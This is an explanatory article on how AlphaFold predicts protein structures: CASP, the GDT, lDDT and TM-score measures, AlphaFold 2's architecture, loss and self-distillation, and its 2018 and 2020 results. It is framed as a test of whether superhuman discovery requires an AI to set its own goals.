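# AlphaFold and the question of whether scientific discovery needs self-set goals

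## Proteins, the Protein Data Bank, CASP and the claim under test

AlphaFold is a family of artificial intelligence systems that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, built the systems and trained them on structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about half a century. In 2024 two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. AlphaFold also bears on whether a machine can make discoveries beyond human reach without choosing its own questions, because people picked the problem, the data and the measure of success. If its results are superhuman discoveries, then at least some such discoveries don't require the machine to set its own goals. The results would be much weaker evidence for this if they only fill gaps between structures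 that laboratories had already found.

### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that cells link end to end in an order that genes specify. Living things use twenty standard kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. A typical protein has a few hundred residues. Each residue adds the same few atoms to the chain's backbone and carries a side chain, which differs between kinds of amino acid and may be bulky or small, oily or electrically charged.

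In water, most such chains fold into a compact shape, as the oily side chains cluster on the inside and atoms of the backbone form weak bonds with each other. The backbone often coils like a spring, forming a helix, or runs nearly straight, forming a strand. Several strands lie side by side to make a sheet. A domain is a part of the protein that folds as a unit. Small proteins have one domain and large ones may have many. The fold of a domain is the arrangement of its helices and strands in space and the order in which the chain connects them. Two domains can have the same fold even if their sequences have little in common, so there are far fewer folds than proteins.

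Biologists want to know these shapes because the work of a protein depends on them. An enzyme speeds up a reaction because it has a pocket into which the right molecule fits, and many drugs act by occupying such a pocket. There are three main ways to find a structure by experiment:

- In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and work back from the pattern of scattered rays to the positions of the atoms. Growing the crystal is often the slow part, and some proteins never form one.
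- In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they put the dissolved protein in a strong magnet and read signals that show which atoms lie near each other. This suits small proteins best.
- In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice, photograph them with an electron microscope and combine a very large number of blurred images into one model. This suits large assemblies.

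Determining a protein's structure by experiment commonly takes months, and a difficult one takes years. Experimenters worked for ten years on Af1503, a small protein in a cell membrane, without determining its structure.

### Two meanings of the folding problem

The hope of determining a protein's structure without an experiment goes back to the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen. Around 1960 he and his colleagues took ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues, and unraveled it with chemicals until it stopped working. When they removed the chemicals, the chain refolded and the enzyme recovered its activity, with no help from a living cell. Anfinsen concluded that under normal conditions the sequence alone determines the structure, and that the structure is the arrangement with the lowest free energy (roughly, the most stable one). The hypothesis has known exceptions. Some proteins need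 helper molecules to fold, others have no stable shape, and a few take two distinct ones. But it holds widely enough to make it worth trying to compute a protein's structure from its sequence.

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out why nobody could find a protein's folded shape by trying every possibility. In the usual textbook version of his argument, a chain has 100 residues and each can sit in only three positions, which gives 3^100 arrangements, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying ten trillion of them every second would take more than 10^27 years, and the universe is a little over 10^10 years old. Real proteins of this size often fold in a fraction of a second, so they cannot be searching at random. Levinthal inferred that folding follows particular routes on which early steps narrow down the later ones.

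These two arguments concern different problems, both called the "protein folding problem." One is to predict a protein's final structure from its sequence. The other is to explain the steps and forces by which the chain reaches that structure, and why it gets there so fast. A method can solve the prediction problem without advancing the explanation.

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and much of the disagreement over whether it "solved" protein folding comes from confusing that problem with explaining how proteins fold. A caption in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) describes the question as how a string of molecules folds into its shape, and says artificial intelligence recently solved it. Some researchers reply that the problem remains open because AlphaFold did not reveal the mechanism of folding. They are right about the mechanism,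 but the caption would be right, or nearly so, if its question had been what shape the string ends up in.

### The Protein Data Bank

Crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank (PDB) in 1971 as a public archive of protein structures, starting with seven. Journals later required authors to deposit their structures there as a condition of publication, and by the time DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 the archive held about 170,000. By then biologists knew the sequences of more than 200 million proteins, because reading a sequence had become far cheaper than finding a structure. That is roughly one structure for every 1,200 sequences, and the actual coverage is lower because many entries repeat a protein with a different drug bound to it or one residue altered.

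Any system that learns from the PDB learns from a non-random sample of the proteins in nature. The archive over-represents proteins that form crystals and proteins that somebody had a reason and funding to study. Most entries also show only one shape, although many proteins move.

The archive's entries are dated, though, which makes it very convenient for judging such a system. A researcher can train a program on everything the PDB released before a certain date and test it on later entries. The researcher can also measure how much each new structure differs from all the older ones, which the program could have learned from. Few other fields in which machines have matched experts keep such a complete record of the training material.

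### CASP, the blind test

Dates alone do not ensure a fair test, because someone who already knows the answer can adjust a method until it fits. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) exists to prevent this. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set it up in 1994, and it has taken place every two years since, usually with more than 100 research groups.

CASP still follows the outline of its first round, which *Predictive and Experimental Approaches for Elucidating Protein–Protein Interactions and Quaternary Structures* divides into target collection, prediction and assessment. The organisers ask experimenters for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have just solved but not yet made public. If the structure is already solved, the PDB holds the entry back. The organisers release only the sequences, and each group has a limited time to submit its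 models, typically up to five per target. When the experimental structure is ready, independent scientists compare the models with it. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains that the test is blind on both sides, since the predictors do not know the structures and the assessors do not know whose predictions they are judging.

A target's difficulty depends mainly on whether the PDB already holds the structure of a related protein. If it does, predictors can use that structure, called a template, as a starting point, and CASP classes the target as template-based modelling. If nobody can find a usable template, the target is classed as free modelling. Free-modelling targets matter most for checking whether a program is copying known structures, but there have never been many of them, and truly new folds among them have become rare. In 2011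 the organisers added a rolling version of the experiment, outside the usual season, to gather more template-free targets. The handful of proteins in each round is enough to rank the entrants, but it gives limited evidence of how a method behaves on shapes unlike any in the archive.

CASP has widened as prediction methods have improved. In *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*, Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues (2025) list nine categories for the sixteenth round, held in 2024, including RNA and DNA, assemblies of several molecules, the binding of drug-like molecules, and proteins with more than one shape. Until recently, they explain, methods predicted single shapes too poorly for a test of multiple shapes to make sense. The organisers also made the test of assemblies more realistic. In earlier rounds they told predictors how many copies of each chain an assembly contains, which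 a biologist with a new protein usually does not know. In 2024 they first released 30 of the 40 protein assemblies without this information, and supplied it two weeks later.

The US National Institutes of Health funded CASP until 2025 and then did not renew the grant. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, now helps to fund CASP on an interim basis. This could matter for future rounds, but it cannot have affected those of 2018 and 2020, in which DeepMind competed.

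### How to score a predicted structure

Judging a prediction's accuracy requires measuring how far it is from the experimental structure. The unit is the ångström, one ten-billionth of a metre. Each residue has a central backbone atom called the α-carbon, and the α-carbons of neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

CASP's traditional measure is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and finds the largest share of residues whose α-carbons it can bring within 1 ångström of their true positions. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score is the average of the four percentages:

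GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a protein has 100 residues, and a prediction places 70 of them within 1 ångström, 85 within 2, 95 within 4 and all 100 within 8. The score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 87.5 out of a possible 100. The shares are cumulative, so a residue off by half an ångström counts in all four, while one off by 3 ångströms counts in only two and earns half the credit.

GDT_TS has two weaknesses. It measures only the backbone, so it gives no information about the side chains, which may affect whether a drug binds. It also uses a single overlay for the whole chain. If a prediction gets two equal-sized domains exactly right but the angle of the hinge between them wrong, the overlay can fit only one domain, and the score drops towards 50.

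The local distance difference test, or lDDT, compares the structures without overlaying them. It takes every pair of atoms from different residues that lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure, and checks whether their distance in the prediction matches to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the share of distances that pass, averaged over the four tolerances. If two atoms are 7 ångströms apart in the experiment and 8.5 in the prediction, the error is 1.5, which passes the two looser tolerances and fails the two stricter ones. The protein with the bad hinge would score well on lDDT, since almost all the short distances lie inside one domain or the other. For the same reason, lDDT is a poor guide to whether the domains sit correctly relative to each other.

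The third measure, the TM-score (for template modelling), answers a coarser question: does the prediction have the right overall shape? It again lays one chain over the other, but gives each residue a credit that shrinks smoothly with its error d:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²)

Here L is the length of the protein, the sum runs over its residues, and the program picks the overlay that maximizes the total. The scale d₀ grows with length, from about 3.7 ångströms for a protein of 100 residues to about 6.4 for one of 300, so that scores for short and long proteins are comparable. A residue whose error equals d₀ contributes half as much as one with no error. The score lies between 0 and 1. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* reports that a value above 0.5 indicates that the two structures have the same fold, as defined by the standard catalogues of folds. Researchers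 can therefore also use the TM-score to check whether a shape is new, by comparing two experimental structures with each other, or a prediction with the whole PDB.

### The AlphaFold versions

DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in the 2018 CASP round and won. AlphaFold 2, a new design, won the 2020 round, and DeepMind published its method and code in July 2021. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for assemblies of several protein chains, followed in October 2021. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind DNA, RNA and small molecules.

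### The claim under test

The clearest recent argument that very capable machines must direct their own search is a position paper from Google DeepMind, the developer of AlphaFold. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. They call a system open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. Novel means that however much the observer has seen, some later product will be harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnable means that seeing more of the earlier products makes a given later one easier to predict. A television showing random noise is not novel in this sense, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of the noise has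 nothing further to learn.

A system can be open-ended in this sense without setting its own goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because during training it kept producing play that surprised experts and that they could learn from. But people gave AlphaGo its one goal, to win at Go. Hughes and colleagues separately discuss agents that set their own goals, as an extension of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The claim about self-set goals therefore goes a step further than the paper's title and needs its own wording, in a weaker and a stronger version.

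> *Strong claim*: no system can make a superhuman discovery unless it sets its own goals.

> *Weak claim*: no system can go on making discoveries without end, across many fields, unless it sets its own goals.

A self-set goal here is a target or question that the system chooses to pursue. Its opposite is a fixed objective, a measure of success that people choose before training and the system cannot change. A discovery is a true claim that nobody knew before and evidence has since established.

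One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong claim, but the weak claim can survive any number of single discoveries in one field, because it concerns what happens when the field runs out of questions that people thought to ask. Hughes and colleagues are much closer to the weak claim, and they grant that AlphaGo reached superhuman intelligence in a narrow domain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who work at the same company, have since given some support to each side in *From AGI to ASI*. They place AlphaFold's structures mostly among achievements that explore a conceptual space people had already laid out, and they suspect that a true superintelligence would have to create new spaces. They also allow that superhuman performance may not strictly require a system that pursues its own goals.

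AlphaFold is a good test of the strong claim because it indisputably has no self-set goals, which is one of the three things a counterexample needs. The second is superhuman performance, for which there is respectable support. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues sort AI systems by performance and breadth, and they place AlphaFold among the narrow systems that outperform all humans, the top row for narrow systems. They describe their placements as approximate. The chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish share that row, but chess is a game people invented, whereas a protein's shape is a fact about nature that a laboratory can check.

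A defender of the strong claim can most easily dispute the third requirement, discovery. An unchecked prediction may not count as a discovery. And AlphaFold may only interpolate, meaning that it is accurate only for proteins close, by some stated measure, to those in the archive it learned from. The strength of the interpolation objection depends on what AlphaFold took from the archive and what its makers trained it to do with it.

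## How AlphaFold was trained, and to do what

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that depend on many millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, DeepMind started with random weights, ran the network on proteins whose structures were known, scored each prediction with an error formula (the loss), and shifted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. DeepMind repeated this for about ten million examples and then froze the weights, so the system doesn't learn from the proteins users submit.

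*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the trained system as outputting "the protein structure most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure." That isn't quite the same as the protein's shape on its own in water. For example, some proteins fold only around a haem, a chemical group that holds an iron atom. AlphaFold 2 can output the shape that fits around the haem even when the user submits only the protein's sequence, because the PDB structures of related proteins include the haem.

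### The alignment and the templates

ORF8, a protein of 106 residues from the virus that causes COVID-19, was among the hardest targets in the 2020 CASP round. To predict its structure, the user supplies a string of 106 letters, one for each residue. Before the network runs, standard programs search several databases for similar sequences from other organisms. One database, the custom-made Big Fantastic Database, covers about 2.2 billion protein sequences, many from genetic material that researchers had collected in bulk from soil and seawater. The programs line up the matches under the target sequence to form a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), in which each row is one protein and each column is one position in the chain.

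Another program searches the PDB for templates, and AlphaFold 2 can use up to four of them. In a copy of AlphaFold 2's default settings published by the Beijing company DP Technology (2021), three of the five trained networks use no templates. These three networks cannot copy a structure from their input, although their weights still depend on the structures they were trained on.

The alignment is useful because of coevolution. Here is an invented example with six related proteins, each eight residues long:

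| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A | K | L | G | V | S | E | F |
| Relative 1 | A | K | L | G | I | T | E | F |
| Relative 2 | S | E | L | G | V | T | K | F |
| Relative 3 | A | E | I | G | V | S | K | F |
| Relative 4 | S | R | L | G | I | S | D | F |
| Relative 5 | A | R | L | G | V | T | D | Y |

The letters K and R stand for amino acids with a positive charge, and E and D for those with a negative charge. Columns 5 and 6 both vary, but knowing the letter in one doesn't help predict the letter in the other. Columns 2 and 7 vary together, so whenever one has a positive amino acid, the other has a negative one.

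The likely explanation is that residues 2 and 7 touch in the folded protein and their opposite charges attract. If a mutation replaced the K at position 2 with an E, the two negative charges would repel each other, and the protein might no longer fold properly. A second mutation that made position 7 positive would repair the damage. Organisms with only one of the two mutations would tend to leave fewer descendants, so the sequences that survive mostly have both or neither. Detecting this correlation therefore gives a hint that two residues five places apart in the chain are close together in the folded protein.

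Six sequences would be far too few to rely on. If the target is closely related to relative 1, relative 2 to relative 3, and relative 4 to relative 5, the whole pattern could come from a couple of mutations in distant ancestors that coincided by chance. The signal becomes reliable only with many sequences that have evolved separately for a long time.

Researchers used coevolution to predict contacts well before AlphaFold. They usually computed the correlations with a fixed statistical formula and passed the result to a separate program that folded the chain. AlphaFold 2 takes the alignment itself as input, and training determines how the network uses it.

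### From alignment to atoms

The network keeps two grids of numbers. The alignment representation has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair representation has a cell for every pair of residues, or 106 × 106 = 11,236 cells for ORF8. Each cell holds 128 numbers that encode how the two residues relate, including how far apart they probably are. Without templates, a pair's cell at first encodes only which amino acids the two residues are and how far apart they are along the chain.

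The Evoformer, the main part of the network, updates both grids in 48 successive blocks. Each block relies largely on attention, in which each cell takes a weighted average of information from other cells, with weights that depend on the cells' contents. Attention along a row combines information from different positions of one protein, and attention down a column compares the same position across species. The pair grid also influences the row weights, so two residues with a strong relation there exchange more information in the alignment grid.

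Coevolution gets into the pair representation through a step called the outer product mean. For each pair of columns, the network multiplies each sequence's entries in the two columns and averages the products over all the sequences. The invented alignment shows why this works. If a positive residue counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, column 2 averages 1/3 and column 7 averages −1/3. If the columns were unrelated, their product would average about −1/9, but it averages −1 because the charges are opposite in every row. AlphaFold 2 uses 32 numbers per residue at this step instead of one and learns how to assign them during training, so it can pick up relations that don't involve charge.

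The triangle updates then help make the pair representation consistent. Distances between points in space constrain each other. If residue A is 5 ångströms from C, and C is 5 ångströms from B, then A and B are at most 10 ångströms apart. The network therefore updates the cell for A and B using the cells for A and C and for B and C, for every possible C. This doesn't force the distances to agree, but it makes agreement easier to learn. One version of the update multiplies the cells, and another uses attention. Jumper and colleagues got high accuracy with either version alone and higher accuracy with both.

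After the last block, the structure module uses the pair representation and the target's row of the alignment to compute positions. It treats each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle that can move independently of the others. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation. Over eight rounds, the module shifts and rotates each triangle by amounts the network computes.

In each round, the residues exchange information through invariant point attention, which takes into account where they currently are. For each residue, the network computes a few points in space at positions defined relative to that residue's triangle. It then measures the distances between the points of different residues, and residues whose points are closer together influence each other more. The attention is called "invariant" because rotating the whole protein doesn't change these distances and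 so doesn't affect the result.

The structure module lets neighbouring residues separate temporarily, so every part of the chain can move at once. Besides the triangles, it predicts up to seven angles per residue for the bonds that can rotate. Standard bond lengths and bond angles then determine the positions of all the atoms other than hydrogen.

The network then takes its own output as an extra input and runs again, which DeepMind calls recycling. By default it repeats three times, so each protein passes through the 48 Evoformer blocks four times. To follow the process, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each block, which gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, the network found the right shape for both domains within the first few blocks. For ORF8, it rearranged helices and strands through nearly the full depth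 before it settled on a good structure. This is a search of a sort, but for a better answer to the question the user entered.

After the CASP round, DeepMind dropped a step that averaged several runs per network, because it added almost no accuracy. Without that step, one network predicts the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on a single graphics processor, not counting the database search.

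### The loss

DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to 30 April 2018. To keep heavily studied proteins from dominating, it grouped chains with at least 40% of their sequence in common and sampled each chain in a larger group less often. Each training example was a stretch of up to 256 residues from one chain.

Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a walkthrough of the system with a working reimplementation, gives the loss from the supplement to the original paper:

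L = 0.5 (L_FAPE + L_aux) + 0.3 L_dist + 2 L_msa + 0.01 L_conf

The weights in this sum do not rank the terms by importance, because the terms are on different scales.

L_FAPE is the frame aligned point error, the main measure of whether the atoms are in the right place. A frame is the position and orientation of one residue in space. To compute the error, the program overlays the predicted structure on the experimental one so that residue i coincides in both, in position and in orientation, and then measures how far atom j is from its true place:

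d_ij = ‖ T_i⁻¹ x_j − (T_i*)⁻¹ x_j* ‖

Here T_i is the predicted frame of residue i and x_j is the predicted position of atom j. The starred symbols are their experimental counterparts. The expression T_i⁻¹ x_j gives the position of atom j in a coordinate system that moves and turns with residue i. The program repeats the measurement for every frame and every atom, caps each distance at 10 ångströms, and averages:

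FAPE = (1/10) × mean over all i and j of min(d_ij, 10)

Dividing by 10 puts the result between 0 and 1. An atom 2 ångströms out of place counts as 0.2 in the average, and an atom 25 ångströms out of place counts as 1, the same as one 10 ångströms out.

FAPE scores a prediction by how accurately it places the surroundings of each residue, measured from that residue. Turning or moving the whole predicted protein doesn't change the score, but a mirror image of the right answer scores badly. A structure and its mirror image have the same distances between atoms, so a loss that compared only distances would score them the same. Handedness matters because cells build proteins from amino acids of one handedness, and the proteins' helices coil in one direction. Jumper and colleagues name FAPE as the main reason AlphaFold 2 gets the handedness right.

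Because of the cap, which DeepMind calls the clamp, reducing an error from 40 ångströms to 30 doesn't lower the loss, but reducing one from 3 ångströms to 1 does. In the earlier example, a protein has two equal domains, both correct, and a wrong angle at the hinge between them. Half of the frame–atom pairs lie within a single domain and add nothing to the error, so the clamped loss cannot exceed about 0.5 however badly the hinge is bent. Using the clamp in every batch of training examples would do little to correct large mistakes in how domains sit relative to each other, so DeepMind left it off the backbone part of the loss in one batch out of ten.

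L_FAPE applies to all atoms of the final structure, including the side chains. L_aux applies FAPE to the backbone after each of the structure module's eight rounds and averages the results, which trains every round to produce a reasonable structure. L_aux also penalises errors in the rotatable angles.

The distance-map term, L_dist, gives the Evoformer direct feedback about distances, bypassing the structure module. A small layer takes the pair representation and, for each pair of residues, assigns probabilities to 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 ångströms, the last of which also includes all greater distances. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true range. It is about 0.7 if that probability is 50% and about 3 if it is 5%.

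L_msa is the masked-alignment term. Before each training example, the program picks 15% of the entries in the alignment and hides most of them or swaps them for other letters. The network has to restore the originals, and cross-entropy again sets the penalty. In the invented alignment, if the program hid the D in the bottom row of column 7, the network could guess a negative residue from the R in column 2. To do well, it has to learn which positions vary together. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper presents this task as a generalisation of coevolution. The term can be computed from sequences alone, without experimental structures.

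L_conf trains the system's estimate of its own error, pLDDT.

After the first stage, which took about a week, DeepMind trained the network for about four more days on longer stretches of 384 residues and with two further terms. One scores predictions of which atoms the experiment could locate, since loose parts of a protein often leave no clear trace. The other penalises impossible geometry, such as stretched bonds between neighbouring residues or overlapping atoms. No term in either stage measures a structure's energy, even though Anfinsen's hypothesis defines the native structure by its energy. DeepMind applies a conventional energy model to the finished structure to tidy up its bonds, but Jumper and colleagues found that this did not improve accuracy by GDT or lDDT.

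### The system's estimates of its own error

AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called the predicted lDDT or pLDDT. It estimates the residue's lDDT against an experimental structure, computed on α-carbons only. During training, the program computes the true score from a known experimental structure and compares the estimate with it. The network divides its probability among 50 ranges of scores, each two points wide, and the cross-entropy loss is larger when it gives less probability to the range containing the true score. The pLDDT is the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by these probabilities. DeepMind trained this prediction only on experimental structures of reasonably high resolution, because low-resolution structures are a poor standard for judging errors.

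Jumper and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,795 chains from PDB entries released after the training cut-off. The correlation with the true lDDT was 0.76, and the best-fitting line was lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true lDDT of about 88.6 on average. pLDDT is therefore accurate on average for the kinds of proteins that laboratories deposit in the PDB, but it can be far from the true score for an individual protein.

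Because pLDDT estimates a local score, it can, like lDDT, be high in both domains of the protein with the bad hinge, even though the domains are misplaced relative to each other. The predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates errors in relative position. It is a table with an entry for each ordered pair of residues. The entry for residues i and j is the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of j when the prediction and the true structure are overlaid on residue i, as they are in FAPE. If the PAE is low between residues in different domains, the domains are probably placed correctly relative to each other. If it is high, each domain may still be right, but the angle and distance between them are close to a guess.

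The network learns PAE the same way it learns pLDDT, by minimizing cross-entropy against the real errors, which are sorted into 64 ranges, mostly half an ångström wide. DeepMind added this objective after the 2020 CASP round by training the finished networks a little longer. An estimated TM-score for the whole chain, pTM, is calculated from the same table. On the 10,795 chains, its correlation with the true TM-score was 0.85.

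### Self-distillation

DeepMind used the network to turn some of the many sequences without a known structure into extra training data, in a procedure known as self-distillation:

1. It trained a first network on PDB structures alone.
2. It ran that network on 355,993 varied sequences from a public database, Uniclust30, with their full alignments.
3. It filtered the predictions by confidence and kept the better ones.
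4. It trained a new network of the same design from scratch, and drew 75% of the examples from the predicted structures and 25% from the PDB.

Three out of every four examples that the final network trained on were structures that no experimenter had determined. Jumper and colleagues report that training on them considerably improved the network's accuracy, although the design already reached high accuracy when trained on the PDB alone.

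The second network could improve by training on the first network's predictions partly because it had a harder task. The first network worked from full alignments, while the second had to predict the same structure from thinned-out alignments and random stretches of the chain. The second network also trained on many protein families that the PDB covers sparsely or not at all.

In a limited sense, then, AlphaFold 2 made most of its own data. It produced the structures, but people chose the database of proteins, the confidence filter, the proportions of the mixture and the number of rounds, and the same fixed loss scored the second network. To set its own goals, the system would have to pick which proteins were worth studying, for instance, or decide that how a protein binds a drug matters more than its overall shape. The training procedure did not let it do either.

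AlphaGo also learned from material it generated itself. When it plays itself, the rules of Go determine who won, so every game gives it a true result it did not have before. Self-distillation has no such check. If the first network confidently predicted a wrong structure, the second network trained on it as though it were a measurement. The procedure added information from sequences, but all the direct evidence about shape still came from experiments.

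### What happens when parts are missing

Jumper and colleagues tested which components mattered by running ablations, in which they removed or replaced a component, retrained the network, and compared its accuracy with that of the complete system. They used two test sets, the 87 domains from the 2020 CASP round and 2,261 newer PDB chains for which the archive had little to use as a template. They conclude that many different mechanisms contribute to the accuracy, and they single out recycling, which improved it markedly while adding little training time. In his Nobel slides, Jumper answers the question of which parts mattered with "All of it," then lists further ideas he had no time to describe. He is judging work he led, but the ablations are consistent with his answer.

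AlphaFold's accuracy also depended on its sequence databases. When Jumper and colleagues re-ran the CASP proteins without the Big Fantastic Database, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points of GDT. It fell by 0.7 without MGnify, another large collection of sequences from environmental samples, and by 6.1 without either, so each database mostly makes up for the loss of the other. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, probably because the remaining databases held very few relatives of those proteins.

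The depth of the alignment explains this pattern. Jumper and colleagues measured depth as the typical number of effective sequences per position. They gave less weight to sequences more than 80% identical to others, because a hundred nearly identical sequences give the network little more information than one. On PDB chains released after the training cut-off, accuracy fell substantially when this number was below about 30. Above about 100, more sequences brought only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape in its early blocks, but depends on it much less to refine that shape.

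AlphaFold 2 generally does badly on proteins with no known relatives, which are fairly common in viruses. This is a serious limit on what the system learned. A real protein folds without any information about its relatives, so if AlphaFold 2 had fully learned the physics of folding, a single sequence would usually be enough for it too. Much of its accuracy comes from the evolutionary record in billions of sequences, and its predictions get worse where few related sequences are known. If Jumper and colleagues are right about the early blocks, the network may still have learned something general about which shapes are plausible, which it uses once the alignment has brought it close to the right structure. How far that knowledge extends beyond the training structures is the harder part of the interpolation question. Outside groups, including the OpenFold project, have since studied it by retraining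 the design themselves.

### What people supplied and what the network learned

AlphaFold 2's design came out of several years of human trial and error. According to Jumper's slides, the team first responded to the 2018 system by working without evolutionary data, to learn how to build physics into a network. In about October 2018, it fed the old system's distance predictions into a new structure module. This version scored about 2 GDT points lower than the published system, but it convinced the team that one network could go all the way from sequence to structure. The team then started over on the evolutionary data, and training the network to fill in masked alignments gave better results than its earlier work almost at once. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the method in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, credits the system's success to many conceptual innovations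 that have nothing to do with computing power.

| Ingredient | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Structures | The experimental structures that laboratories had released through the PDB by 30 April 2018 |
| Sequences | Databases covering billions of proteins, and the programs that search and align them |
| Chemistry | Standard bond lengths and bond angles for each amino acid |
| Architecture | The two representations, the triangle updates, the structure module and recycling |
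| Loss | Every term, its weight in the sum, and the 10-ångström clamp |
| Extra training data | The choice of 355,993 sequences, the confidence filter and the 75/25 mixture |
| Stopping rule | Training until the results stopped improving, at about ten million examples, then a shorter second stage |

In learning its weights, the network acquired several abilities that nobody had programmed. It learned which patterns in an alignment indicate contact, without being given a formula for correlation. It learned to place hydrogen bonds, the weak bonds that hold helices and sheets together, although no term in the loss refers to them. It positions side chains correctly around a zinc ion that is absent from both its input and its output. It also learned to estimate the likely error in its own predictions, so biologists can judge which parts of a structure to trust before anyone has done the experiment.

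## In what sense AlphaFold is superhuman

Calling AlphaFold superhuman could mean that it is better than human experts at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, better than the software those experts used before it, or better than measuring the structure in a laboratory. AlphaFold 2 beat the earlier software by a very wide margin. It also beat human predictors, who depended heavily on that software. It comes close to laboratory experiment but does not generally match it.

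### The 2018 and 2020 rounds of CASP

CASP compares groups by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a group's GDT_TS on a target exceeds the average for all groups. In the main ranking, the organisers count below-average results as zero and add up each group's scores over all the targets. The total shows how far a group stood out from its rivals, but it doesn't measure accuracy because it depends on how well the other groups did.

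DeepMind's first entry, in 2018, was the best of a strong field. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes its three methods, which combined the predictions of three networks. On free-modelling targets, which have no usable template, AlphaFold's z-scores totalled 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. It produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 domains in that class, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. But it had the best model for only about a third of all targets. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) calls its overall performance more incremental than transformational. Other leading groups also used neural networks to predict distances between residues that year.

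AlphaFold's lead was much larger in 2020. In the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *TS Analysis*, CASP's own ranking for that round, AlphaFold 2's z-scores add up to 244.0 over 92 domains. The second-ranked group, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, totaled 92.1.

AlphaFold 2's backbones had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues calculated these errors on 87 domains from the distances between predicted and measured α-carbons, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone to within an atom's width. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. These are the developers' own calculations, but the independent assessors reached a similar verdict. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors,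 report a median GDT_TS of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2.

Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*, assessed the 38 hardest domains, comprising 23 free-modelling targets and 15 borderline cases. AlphaFold 2 averaged a GDT_TS of 84.6. The best models from all other groups, chosen separately for each domain, averaged 66.5. This comparison favours the other groups, since none of them did that well alone.

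AlphaFold 2's lead was largest where there was no template to copy. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, gives these average TM-scores:

| Entry in the 2020 round | Type | All 87 targets | Easy template-based (22) | Free modelling (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Human group | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| BAKER | Human group | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| FEIG-R2 | Human group | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
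| Zhang-Server | Server | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Yang-Server | Server | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| BAKER-ROSETTASERVER | Server | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Every method in the table does well on the easy targets. On free-modelling targets, the other methods score between 0.23 and 0.44 points lower, and AlphaFold 2 scores 0.11 lower.

Another group had a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold on four targets in a round with 96 scored units, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

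### How human the competition was

CASP accepts entries from servers and from human groups. A server is a program that receives the sequence and returns its models within 72 hours, without human help. A human group usually has three weeks, and its members may intervene as they like. In practice, they run programs, choose among the results and adjust them. CASP has no category for people who work without a computer.

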